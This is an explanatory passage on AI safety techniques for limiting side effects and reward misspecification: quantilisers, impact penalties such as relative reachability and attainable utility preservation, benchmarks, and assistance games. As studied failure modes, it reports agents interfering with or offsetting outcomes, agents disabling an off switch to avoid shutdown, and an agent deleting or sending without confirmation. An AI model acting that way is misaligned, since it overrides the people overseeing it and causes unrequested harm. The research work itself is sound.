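A *quantiliser* limits the policy more directly. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. The system starts with a reference distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy reward and draws one at random from the top share *q* of the distribution. With *q* = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as *q* shrinks it approaches ordinary optimisation.

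Restricting the draw to a share *q* multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm from action *a*, and no harm is negative, then

$$E_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \sum_a \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{ref}}[c]$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantiliser chooses *a*. If the reference policy causes 0.001 units of harm on average and *q* is 0.01, the quantiliser causes at most 0.1 units. The harm reaches this limit if every harmful action is in the top 1%, so a small reference harm does not make every *q* safe.

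Best-of-*n* selection has a similar bound. The selected answer is one of *n* draws from the reference policy, so its expected harm cannot exceed the combined expected harm of all *n*. This limits expected harm to 100 times that of the reference policy when choosing from 100 answers, and 60,000 times when choosing from 60,000.

In the delivery example, the short route makes up 0.1% of reference trips, all of them in the top 1%. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 therefore takes it 10% of the time, for an average true reward of −8.6. Both figures stay the same if the reward model overrates the short route by 1,000 points instead of 20, because only the ranking matters. Heavy-tailed errors therefore cannot push the rate above this limit, although they can with the KL penalty.

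Taylor also proved that quantilising is the best strategy among those with this limit on harm. This is because, once each action's probability is capped, a strategy gets the highest proxy reward by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

The guarantee weakens over repeated decisions. Suppose serious damage requires two particular actions in a row, and the reference policy takes each one independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The reference policy then causes the damage once in a million attempts. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 may choose each action 10% of the time, so it may cause the damage once in a hundred attempts, 10,000 times as often. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilisers behave poorly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the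 policy, but it relies on an assumption about how costs at different times relate.

### What the reference policy has to get right

All these limits can protect a value that nobody specified. Suppose human couriers rarely damage flowerpots, and the robot's reward includes no penalty for damaging them. A quantiliser based on the couriers' behaviour cannot damage flowerpots more than 1/*q* times as much as the couriers do. The same bound applies to every other harm the couriers seldom cause, whether or not the designer thought of it.

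*When to use quantilization* explains why this assumption is often reasonable. A person writing a reward may forget to mention a possible mistake, but probably not one they often make themselves. But if the couriers routinely break flowerpots where nobody can see, staying close to their behaviour provides little protection.

The limits also restrict improvements that people rarely or never make. If the cell on the short route is harmless paving, taking that route every time would improve the robot's reward by 4 points per trip. The quantiliser takes it on only 10% of trips, so it gains 0.4 points per trip on average. Laidlaw and colleagues' epidemic results are a larger example, in which the full occupancy penalty reached −11.17, compared with −2.65 for training on the true reward. Yu and colleagues object that such limits treat all unusual answers alike, including better ones, and prefer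 to penalise answers whose scores seem uncertain.

Developers can recover some of the lost performance by optimising in stages. They stop while the policy is still close to known behaviour, collect new judgements of what it does, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a total distance *d* into *k* stages adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. It must fail at some point, because β*d* log *k* grows without limit as the stages get smaller and more numerous.

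The reference policy itself may be unsafe in a state nobody anticipated. Suppose couriers used to take the short route on 30% of trips, when the cell was dry paving. Workers have since replaced the paving with wet concrete, but the robot's reference policy comes from the old records.

Following the reference policy now causes an average of 6 points of harm per trip (30% of 20). With *q* = 0.01, the bound is 600, which is useless because a single trip can do at most 20 points of harm. The top 1% of trips all use the short route, so the quantiliser drives into the concrete every time. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the robot does so on 96% of trips.

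The correlation test can be just as misleading. The learned and true rewards agreed exactly on the old paving, so *r* was 1 and the recommended chi-squared penalty, which is proportional to √(1 − *r*²), was zero. The theorem was valid for that paving, but the true reward of crossing the cell has since changed.

If the reference policy had never crossed the cell, the quantiliser would not cross it either, since a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by 1/*q*. An exact KL or chi-squared penalty would also rule out the crossing. The limits therefore work best when the system can avoid the new state by sticking to familiar behaviour. A neural network used as the reference policy may still give the crossing some probability, and its estimate for a situation it has never seen may be poor.

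Sometimes the records of past behaviour contain no safe option, such as when a burst pipe floods both delivery routes. A courier who saw the water could decide to wait, but a policy learned from past deliveries might continue along the usual route.

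## Limiting side effects without a list of what matters

A designer can also protect values that the reward omits by penalising change itself, which requires no record of past behaviour. A robot that loses points for altering its surroundings has a reason to go around a vase even if nobody has told it that vases matter. Such an impact penalty is meant to hold omitted attributes fixed, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, without a list of them.

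Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

The first term is the task reward. The *baseline* *s*′ is the state of the world used for comparison, the *deviation measure* *d* gives the size of the difference from it, and β weights the penalty. Every method of this kind requires a choice of baseline and deviation measure.

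The task reward can outweigh the penalty, and sometimes it should. A robot crossing a room saves only a little time by breaking a vase in its path, so a modest penalty is enough to make it go around. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can exceed the penalty for breaking them. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid making the omelette, however much people wanted it.

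### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as the robot found it. This works when the robot is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues show how it fails when other things change too, using a grid version of a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer at the end, who eats it. The robot's only task is to cross the room, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the robot's penalty rises. The robot can prevent that increase by pushing the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

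The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot gains nothing by interfering. This baseline causes a problem in a different grid, where a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and the robot earns its reward by lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. After collecting its reward, the robot can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

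*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids both problems with the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state that would have resulted if the robot had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of the latest one. Each action is then penalized once, when it earns its reward, and the robot gains nothing by undoing the rescue later.

This baseline can miss delayed harm. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is intact at first, and by the time it breaks, it is broken in the baseline too. The usual fix is to simulate the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the robot idle, and compare the outcomes.

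Even that repair is incomplete, according to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). In its example, a robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Because the forecast includes the broken vase, the robot is penalized when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The ordinary inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the robot never opened the door and the vase is intact, which gives the robot a reason to close the door behind it.

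The robot should cancel the draught it caused in the door example, but it should not undo its rescue of the vase. The two cases differ in whether people wanted the change, and neither baseline contains that information.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. On a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing. Because the stepwise baseline at every moment is a crash, it would not penalize an automated driver for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task.

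### Relative reachability

One way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. The *reachability* of state *y* from state *x* is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi E\left[\gamma^{N}\right]$$

where *N* is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from *x* to *y*. With γ = 1, this is the highest achievable probability of ever getting there. With a smaller γ, slower journeys count for less. The *unreachability* penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state.

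This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the robot does anything irreversible. Breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, so after the first irreversible step the robot has no reason to be careful. *Relative reachability* instead counts how much access to every possible state has declined:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\ 0\big)$$

Suppose a room has 10 possible arrangements, all reachable from the baseline, and γ is 1. Pushing a box into a corner makes 4 of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.4. If this shortcut saves 2 points over a longer route that keeps all 10 reachable, the robot takes the longer route only when 0.4β is more than 2, so the weight β must exceed 5.

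If the longer route also makes 1 arrangement unreachable, the penalties differ by only 0.3, and β must exceed 6.7. But β can also be too high. If the longer route earns 43 points before the penalty and staying put earns 0, the robot stays put once β passes 430.

With γ below 1, the penalty also covers changes that the robot could reverse. At γ = 0.9, if an arrangement goes from 2 steps away to 7, its reachability falls from 0.81 to 0.48. Averaged over ten arrangements, this adds 0.033 to the penalty.

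In the 2018 experiments, the agent kept a table of how quickly it could get from each state to each other state. At first the table listed no connections. When the agent moved from A to B, it updated every entry for a journey that could now include that move. It got the baseline state from a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The table needs an entry for every pair of states, or a million entries for a thousand states, so the exact method works only in small grids.

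### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' 2019 method, *attainable utility preservation*, measures change in how well the robot could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary rewards:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*Q_i*(*s*, *a*) is the Q-value of action *a* for auxiliary reward *i*, which is the most of that reward the robot could expect to collect after taking the action. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is the weight. The robot first explores to learn the Q-values for each auxiliary reward. Before each action, it compares the action's Q-values with those of doing nothing, adds up the differences, and divides by the sum of the do-nothing values so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards does not matter.

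For example, a robot with three auxiliary goals considers pushing a box into a corner.

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after the push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box by the window | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Box in the corner | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Robot at the door | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The differences total 12 and the values after doing nothing total 28, so the penalty is 12/28, or 0.43. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses 0.29 points for the push.

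The method penalizes the push's effect on the second goal even though the push makes that goal easier to achieve. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. If designers are about to switch off a faulty robot, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch raises all the auxiliary values. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. When Krakovna and colleagues later tested such a case with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off switch, while those penalized for any difference left it alone. However, penalizing gains also discourages improvements.

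The auxiliary rewards in the 2019 experiments were random numbers assigned to states, so they contained no information about what people wanted. In a grid with a crate that could get stuck, five of them were enough to make the agent behave carefully. Turner and colleagues explain this by a correlation between goals. Damaged equipment hinders many goals, so a robot that stays able to achieve a few arbitrary ones tends to stay able to achieve the right one.

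Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that easily reversible actions incur only a small penalty. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the robot can get from either of two states to the other in at most *k* steps. Then no reward's attainable value can differ between the two states by more than

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

At worst, the robot collects no reward for *k* steps and then continues as before. With γ = 0.97, attainable values can be as high as 33.3, but a change that takes 3 steps to reverse alters them by at most 2.9. This bound holds for every reward function in this range, including the unknown true one.

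### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Breaking a vase or getting a box stuck matters partly because people may need the vase or box later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) models this as a game in which a person tells the machine its objective only after it has begun to act. Until then, the machine should maximise its expected performance over the objectives the person might plausibly announce.

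In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a method that treats the current task as the first of two. At each step, the method supposes that the current task ends there and a new one begins in the same surroundings. The new task, drawn at random, is to reach one particular state. The system calculates the number of steps, *N_i*, that the best policy for task *i* would need. The task's value is γ to the power *N_i*, or 0 if the state is out of reach. The system averages these values over many possible new tasks and adds a multiple of the average to its reward.

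Used alone, this bonus causes interference. The robot takes the sushi away from the customer because tasks that involve it become impossible once it is eaten. Krakovna and colleagues analyse a two-state case where the default is to leave the first state permanently. With γ = 0.99, the system resists this change unless tasks that need the first state are at most a hundredth as likely as tasks that need the second.

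They therefore add an imaginary reference agent, which has followed a default policy such as doing nothing since the start. A future task counts only when both agents have finished it. If chance plays no part in the environment, its value is

$$V_i(s,s') = \gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\ N_i(s'))}$$

where *s* is the system's current state and *s*′ is the reference agent's. The table applies this with γ = 0.9.

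| Situation | Steps needed by the robot | Steps needed by the reference agent | Value without the reference agent | Value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has pushed a useful box further away | 6 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The robot has pushed the box into a corner | Impossible | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot has brought the box closer | 2 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| The robot has taken the dish, which a customer would have eaten | 3 | Impossible | 0.73 | 0 |

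The robot can lower the value of a future task but cannot raise it above what it would have been under the default. Following the default earns the maximum bonus, so the bonus alone never gives the robot a reason to do anything else. Krakovna and colleagues prove this for environments without randomness, and show that in those environments the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. With its inaction baseline, the method should therefore also encourage the robot to put a rescued vase back on the belt, though the 2020 experiments did not include this case.

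### Tests in small grids

Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning agents in their box environment for a million steps each, with 20 random seeds. The quicker route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck, and the longer one pushes it right, where it can still be moved. Both agents learned to collect a high visible reward, but they ignored whether the box could be moved again because that reward did not take the box into account.

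In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure in the sushi, belt and box grids. They trained an agent for 10,000 episodes with 20 random seeds and tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 300. The table shows results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99, scaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the harmful one.

| Environment | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
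|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi for a customer | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase to rescue from a belt | 0.98 | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
| Box in the way | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

Without a penalty, the agent behaved well most of the time in the first two grids, so the badly chosen baselines caused the harm there. Attainable utility gave similar results. The unreachability penalty failed in the box grid with every baseline. The agent can push the box right and then back, but it ends up on the other side of the box. The exact starting position is lost either way, so both pushes incur the full penalty.

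For the 2020 comparison, Krakovna and colleagues added grids in which the agent collects coins placed among two or three boxes. Coins disappear when collected, so even a careful agent takes irreversible steps. The sushi column shows how many times per episode the agent interfered with the dish, and the other columns show the number of side effects per episode. In these tests, the vase stands on the shortest path.

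| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Coins, two boxes | Coins, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

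Rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state stops working once the task requires even one irreversible step. The exact future-tasks method avoided every side effect in the grids where it could run. The neural network version made larger problems feasible but still allowed about one side effect per episode in the hardest grid.

### SafeLife

These grids have few states and one obvious hazard each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disrupt a pattern just by coming near it. The paper judged that impact measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

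Turner and colleagues adapted attainable utility preservation to SafeLife in 2020. The agent earned the task reward by building grey patterns or removing red ones, and green patterns did not affect it. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end differed from how they would have ended up without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern added about 4 to the score.

There were billions of possible states, too many to give each a random reward, so the researchers generated a single auxiliary reward automatically. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could still obtain after each action. Finally, it trained on the task, with λ rising slowly from 0.001 to 0.1 so that it could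 learn the task before the penalty became strong.

The table compares this result with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty and of an agent that was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | Side effects with attainable utility, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward with attainable utility | Agent that paid for every changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
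| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About equal | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build among more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build while other cells grow at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward |

Penalizing every changed cell protected the green patterns about as well or better where nothing moved unless the agent touched it, but broke down when the surroundings changed by themselves. This weakness of the starting-state baseline also appeared in the sushi grid.

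The benefit varied with the task and the settings. In a separate series of runs on the first task, the agent with default settings earned 98% of the unpenalised reward and caused just over half the side effects, rather than 28%. With larger values of λ, the agent stopped moving. Turner and colleagues tested each agent in the environments it had trained in. Training in more environments tended to increase side effects, though every tested version of the method still caused fewer than training without it.

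### Language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that sends email or deletes files. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to such agents. Several smaller language models score each possible action and a cautious default, which replaces learning values for auxiliary rewards. The penalty for an action adds up how far apart each model's two scores are.

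They also replace the fixed weight with one that adjusts itself. The user sets a target rate α for violations. After each step, the weight changes by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the violation rate cannot stay above the target in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

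The guarantee takes time to become useful. If the weight starts at 0 and a weight of 1 is enough to make the agent always choose the default, the bound is 11 percentage points above the target after 100 steps and about 1 point above it after 1,000. The proof also assumes that someone observes every violation and that the default is always harmless. Overman and Bayati warn that a method that controls a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

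The tests used text adventure games from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, which labels 13 kinds of ethical violation. One model rated the usefulness of each action, and five smaller models judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game, and they count only violations that the agent could have avoided.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
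|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The penalty cut violations substantially with little or no loss of reward when the target was loose. However, people had already named the relevant values in both the benchmark's labels and the instructions to the five judges. The experiment therefore shows that the weight can adjust itself, but it doesn't show that the penalty protects values nobody mentioned.

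*POLAR* (2026) estimates whether a tool call can be reversed and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A call with an exact inverse keeps the full weight of its annotation, while one that the agent can only compensate for loses part of that weight. For example, if the full weight is 1 and compensation leaves 30% of the harm in place, the score is 0.7. Calls that use something up irreversibly or have effects outside the system score 0. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), POLAR rejects calls that score below a threshold.

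*CASEL* (2026) classifies actions as reading, reversible, compensable or irreversible, and can send the last two kinds to a person for approval. It estimates severity separately, from factors such as the number of records affected and the cost of reversal, so deleting one file and deleting a thousand can get different ratings. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller by trying alternative actions from the same saved state. The controller then chooses whether the agent should ask, search, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. *Revisable by Design* (2026) rates how reversible a whole task is, based on the available tools, before the agent begins. It notes that a developer can always erase what an agent has read or concluded but can undo only some of its actions.

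These systems replace a list of values with a list of tools and what each one does. That list is shorter and easier to check, but it still depends on people. *Can You Undo It?* automates its classification once each tool has a record, though writing and reviewing those records still takes judgement.

### Objections and replies

Choosing the weight of a penalty is a value judgement about how much of the task people would give up to avoid a side effect. In the 2018 grids, Krakovna and colleagues made this judgement using the hidden performance function, which no designer has outside a laboratory. Their 2020 method needs only the task reward, because it takes the highest weight at which the agent still completes the task. In the box example, this gives a weight just under 430, far above the 6.7 needed to prevent harm. The rule is weaker when no harmless route exists, because the designer keeps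 lowering the weight until the robot does the damage. The weight needed also rises with the stakes, and would have to exceed 500 instead of 5 if the shortcut to the corner saved 200 points instead of 2.

Some tasks consist of changing the world. A robot that clears a building site cannot avoid a large penalty, but if every way of doing the job incurs the same penalty, it does not affect which one the robot chooses. The penalty still discourages extra damage, as the coin grids showed. Tasks that improve people's options, such as repairing a bridge, are harder because attainable utility preservation penalizes improvements too. A penalty for change can also discourage a change people want but forgot to request, like the new battery for the toy train in Shah and colleagues' tests.

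Reversible actions can also do harm. If the delivery robot parks in front of a fire exit, it can drive away at any time, so the relative reachability penalty is zero with γ = 1 and very small otherwise. Turner and colleagues' bound does not help, because it applies to what the robot could still achieve later, not to what happens to people in the meantime. Reachability also ignores any negative reward incurred on the way back. Krakovna and colleagues mention a state that is one step away, where that step incurs a large negative reward, and suggest adding a term to account for this.

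The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. Leike and colleagues criticized earlier penalties on this ground, since they measured distance between states using a chosen set of variables. Relative reachability needs no distance measure, but it gives every state equal weight. Suppose the state records whether each of many vases is intact, and broken vases cannot be repaired. Breaking the first vase makes half of all states unreachable and adds a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second adds a further 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds less than 0.001, however valuable that vase is. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, possibly with weights learned from human feedback. Using randomly generated goals avoids choosing variables by hand, but it measures only changes in what the agent itself can achieve. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss distant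 effects.

An impact penalty also relies on the robot predicting the consequences of its actions instead of knowing what people value. If a judge never saw the flowerpot behind the wall, the penalty can still protect it, provided that the robot detects the pot and predicts that it will break. But a robot that has never encountered wet concrete cannot predict that its wheels will sink or leave tracks, so it expects to change no more than it would on paving. The agents in these experiments learned what was irreversible by doing it many times in a simulation. Impact penalties are therefore better suited to unspecified values than to unanticipated states.

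### Learning about side effects from examples

Instead of applying a general penalty, designers can use comparisons, demonstrations or corrections to teach the system which changes are bad. Feedback can distinguish a broken vase from a broken egg, which a measure of change can do only with help from the task reward. But the system learns about a side effect from feedback only if an example contains it and the judge notices it. Krakovna and colleagues were unsure how well an agent could learn to avoid side effects in general this way, since that depends on how varied the examples are. They expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable.

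*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) offers some evidence on how far such habits carry over. In its simulated office, each of 18 tools is labelled by its effect: none, reading, correctable writing or destruction. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients may already have read it. To count as safe, an agent must, among other things, get the user's confirmation before any destructive call. A program checks this by replaying the agent's calls.

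Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times in the main test. Training on examples of correct behaviour raised its task success from 53% to 99% with familiar tools, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop it had never seen. Asking for confirmation carried over only partly. When the labels were hidden from the model, it had learned to associate confirmation with particular tool names, and it asked much less often when those names changed. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. Adding examples of wrong calls to avoid worked no better than more training on correct ones.

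Krakovna and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by using the bonus for future tasks as a prior for the learned reward, so that the system treats unexplained changes as bad until it receives feedback that they are acceptable. People would then have to correct only the cases where this caution is misplaced, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, instead of supplying an example of every object a robot could break.

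## Asking people and accepting correction

A robot that treats every unexplained change as bad needs someone to tell it which changes are fine. It can wait for corrections or ask. To decide when asking is worthwhile, it needs a model in which the person takes part in the task and knows things the robot doesn't.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model that researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

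Inverse reinforcement learning usually learns a reward first and then optimises it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in this. First, a robot that copies a person's reward might watch her make coffee each morning and learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. Giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising her reward, whatever it turns out to be, easily fixes this. Second, the method assumes she behaves as if the robot were not there, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would go slowly and show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

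The two-stage method is an assistance game in which the robot eventually works alone. From then on it receives no more information about θ, so it can act on the average of the remaining candidates and ignore its uncertainty. If the human stays involved, the same uncertainty gives the robot a reason to find out more about θ.

It also gives the person a reason to teach. In an example from the paper, she makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best strategy is to make one of each whenever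 θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching on 500 randomly chosen rewards in a grid. A robot using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning had lower regret after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that collected the most reward. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption that they behave efficiently.

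A person's efficient behaviour can also leave the robot permanently unsure of their goal. If the same action is the only best one under two goals, seeing a rational person take it doesn't change the odds between them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this an inference ceiling and analyses when it appears. For example, if a courier's first step is the same for two addresses, taking it doesn't reveal which one they are going to, but pointing could.

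How well an assistance game works depends heavily on its model of the person. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models a person who is still learning what she likes. Simulated robots designed to account for this learning helped most kinds of learner. Robots designed as if she already knew her preferences and only made occasional mistakes could leave her worse off than having no robot.

### What a question is worth

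Suppose the delivery robot gives the unfamiliar cell a 10% chance of being wet concrete. If it can't ask, the short route is worth −5 on average and the long one −7, so it takes the short one. If it can ask a person who will tell it the truth, it takes the short route 90% of the time, for −3, and the long one 10% of the time, for −7, which averages −3.4. Asking is worth up to 1.6 steps, so the robot should go one step out of its way to ask, but not two.

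| Chance of wet concrete | Best average score without asking | Average score with a truthful answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 1% | −3.2 | −3.04 | 0.16 |
| 10% | −5 | −3.4 | 1.6 |
| 20% | −7 | −3.8 | 3.2 |
| 50% | −7 | −5 | 2 |
| 100% | −7 | −7 | 0 |

The question is most valuable when the chance of concrete is 20%, because the two routes are then equally good and the answer always determines which one the robot should take. The answer also applies to every later trip. If the robot would otherwise take the same route a thousand times, asking about the cell at the start is worth up to 1,600 points at a 10% chance of concrete.

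The first row is dangerous because the robot has never considered that the cell might be harmful, so it estimates the value of asking at zero, whatever the cell is made of. If the cell is wet concrete, the robot loses 16 points on every trip compared with the long route and still sees no reason to ask. It also sees no reason to ask about the flowerpot behind the wall if none of its candidate rewards includes flowerpots. Asking can resolve only the doubts the robot already has, unless the person volunteers more than it asked for.

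A robot that plans for the worst case will always take the long route rather than ask, even though the penalty for asking is only a tenth of a step. The long route guarantees −7. Asking also has a worst case of −7 before the penalty, because the answer may be "concrete", so any penalty makes its worst case lower than −7.

The *minimax regret* rule avoids this by picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. On the long route, the robot could regret up to 4 points, if the cell is harmless. A truthful answer cuts that to zero, so the robot will accept a loss of up to 4 points to get one. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared the two rules in a system that asks a user about rewards and recomputes its policy after each answer. The minimax regret policies did much better under the user's true reward than the worst-case policies, though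 they took longer to compute. The system can also use the largest possible regret to decide when to stop asking, because further answers can't help much once that regret falls to an acceptable level.

### Choosing what to ask

Designers often adjust a reward by trial and error until the robot behaves well in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns this process into a series of questions. Each question offers the designer several reward functions, and she picks the one that produces the best behaviour in the training environment. The robot then uses inverse reward design to update the probabilities of its candidate rewards and chooses another question.

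None of the rewards offered to the designer has to be right, because her choice between two poor ones still shows which mistake she minds more. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), in its account of the method, describes another kind of question, in which the designer sets a few weights while the others stay fixed. With both kinds, the robot picks the question with the greatest *expected information gain*, the amount by which it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues report that their method substantially outperformed ordinary inverse reward design in new test environments.

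The answers still concern behaviour in the training environment. If that environment has no lava, the designer's choices give no information about how good or bad lava is, for the same reason that her original reward gave none. Someone has to think of lava first and add a map that contains it.

Information gain also doesn't measure how much an answer is worth. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether a customer prefers parcels on the left or the right of the door, and the difference is worth 0.1 points. If both are equally likely, the answer supplies 1 bit of information, compared with 0.47 bits for the answer about the strange cell. A robot that chooses questions only by information gain would ask about the door first, even though that answer is worth 0.05 points and the one about the cell is worth 1.6.

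Zhang, Durfee and Singh use minimax regret to choose which side effects to ask the user about. Their agent may change a feature of its surroundings only if the user has permitted it. Suppose going through a closed gate would save the delivery robot 6 points, crossing a rug would save 4, and the robot has time for one question. If it asks about the gate and the answer is no, it might still be missing the 4 points from the rug. If it asks about the rug and the answer is no, it might be missing the 6 from the gate. It therefore asks about the gate, and it needs no probabilities to make that choice. It does need a list of features, and it will neither protect nor ask about a feature missing from its description of the world.

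People can answer in several ways, some of which take more effort than others. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that chooses both which situation to ask about and what form the answer should take. It can ask a person to approve an action, rank two actions, demonstrate a safe one or correct the robot as it moves. Approvals and corrections can also include a rating of how severe the side effect is. In one experiment, the feedback was a record of where the person had looked.

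The robot first groups similar states and asks more questions in the groups where recent feedback contradicted its expectations. It then picks the feedback format *f* with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

Here ψ(*f*) is the probability that the person will respond in that format, *C*(*f*) is the effort it takes, and *V_f* measures how far the robot's model still differs from the feedback after training on it. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely received, where *n_f* is the number of times it has received that format by round *t* and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A format therefore ranks higher if people are willing to use it, it takes little effort, and the robot learns from it accurately.

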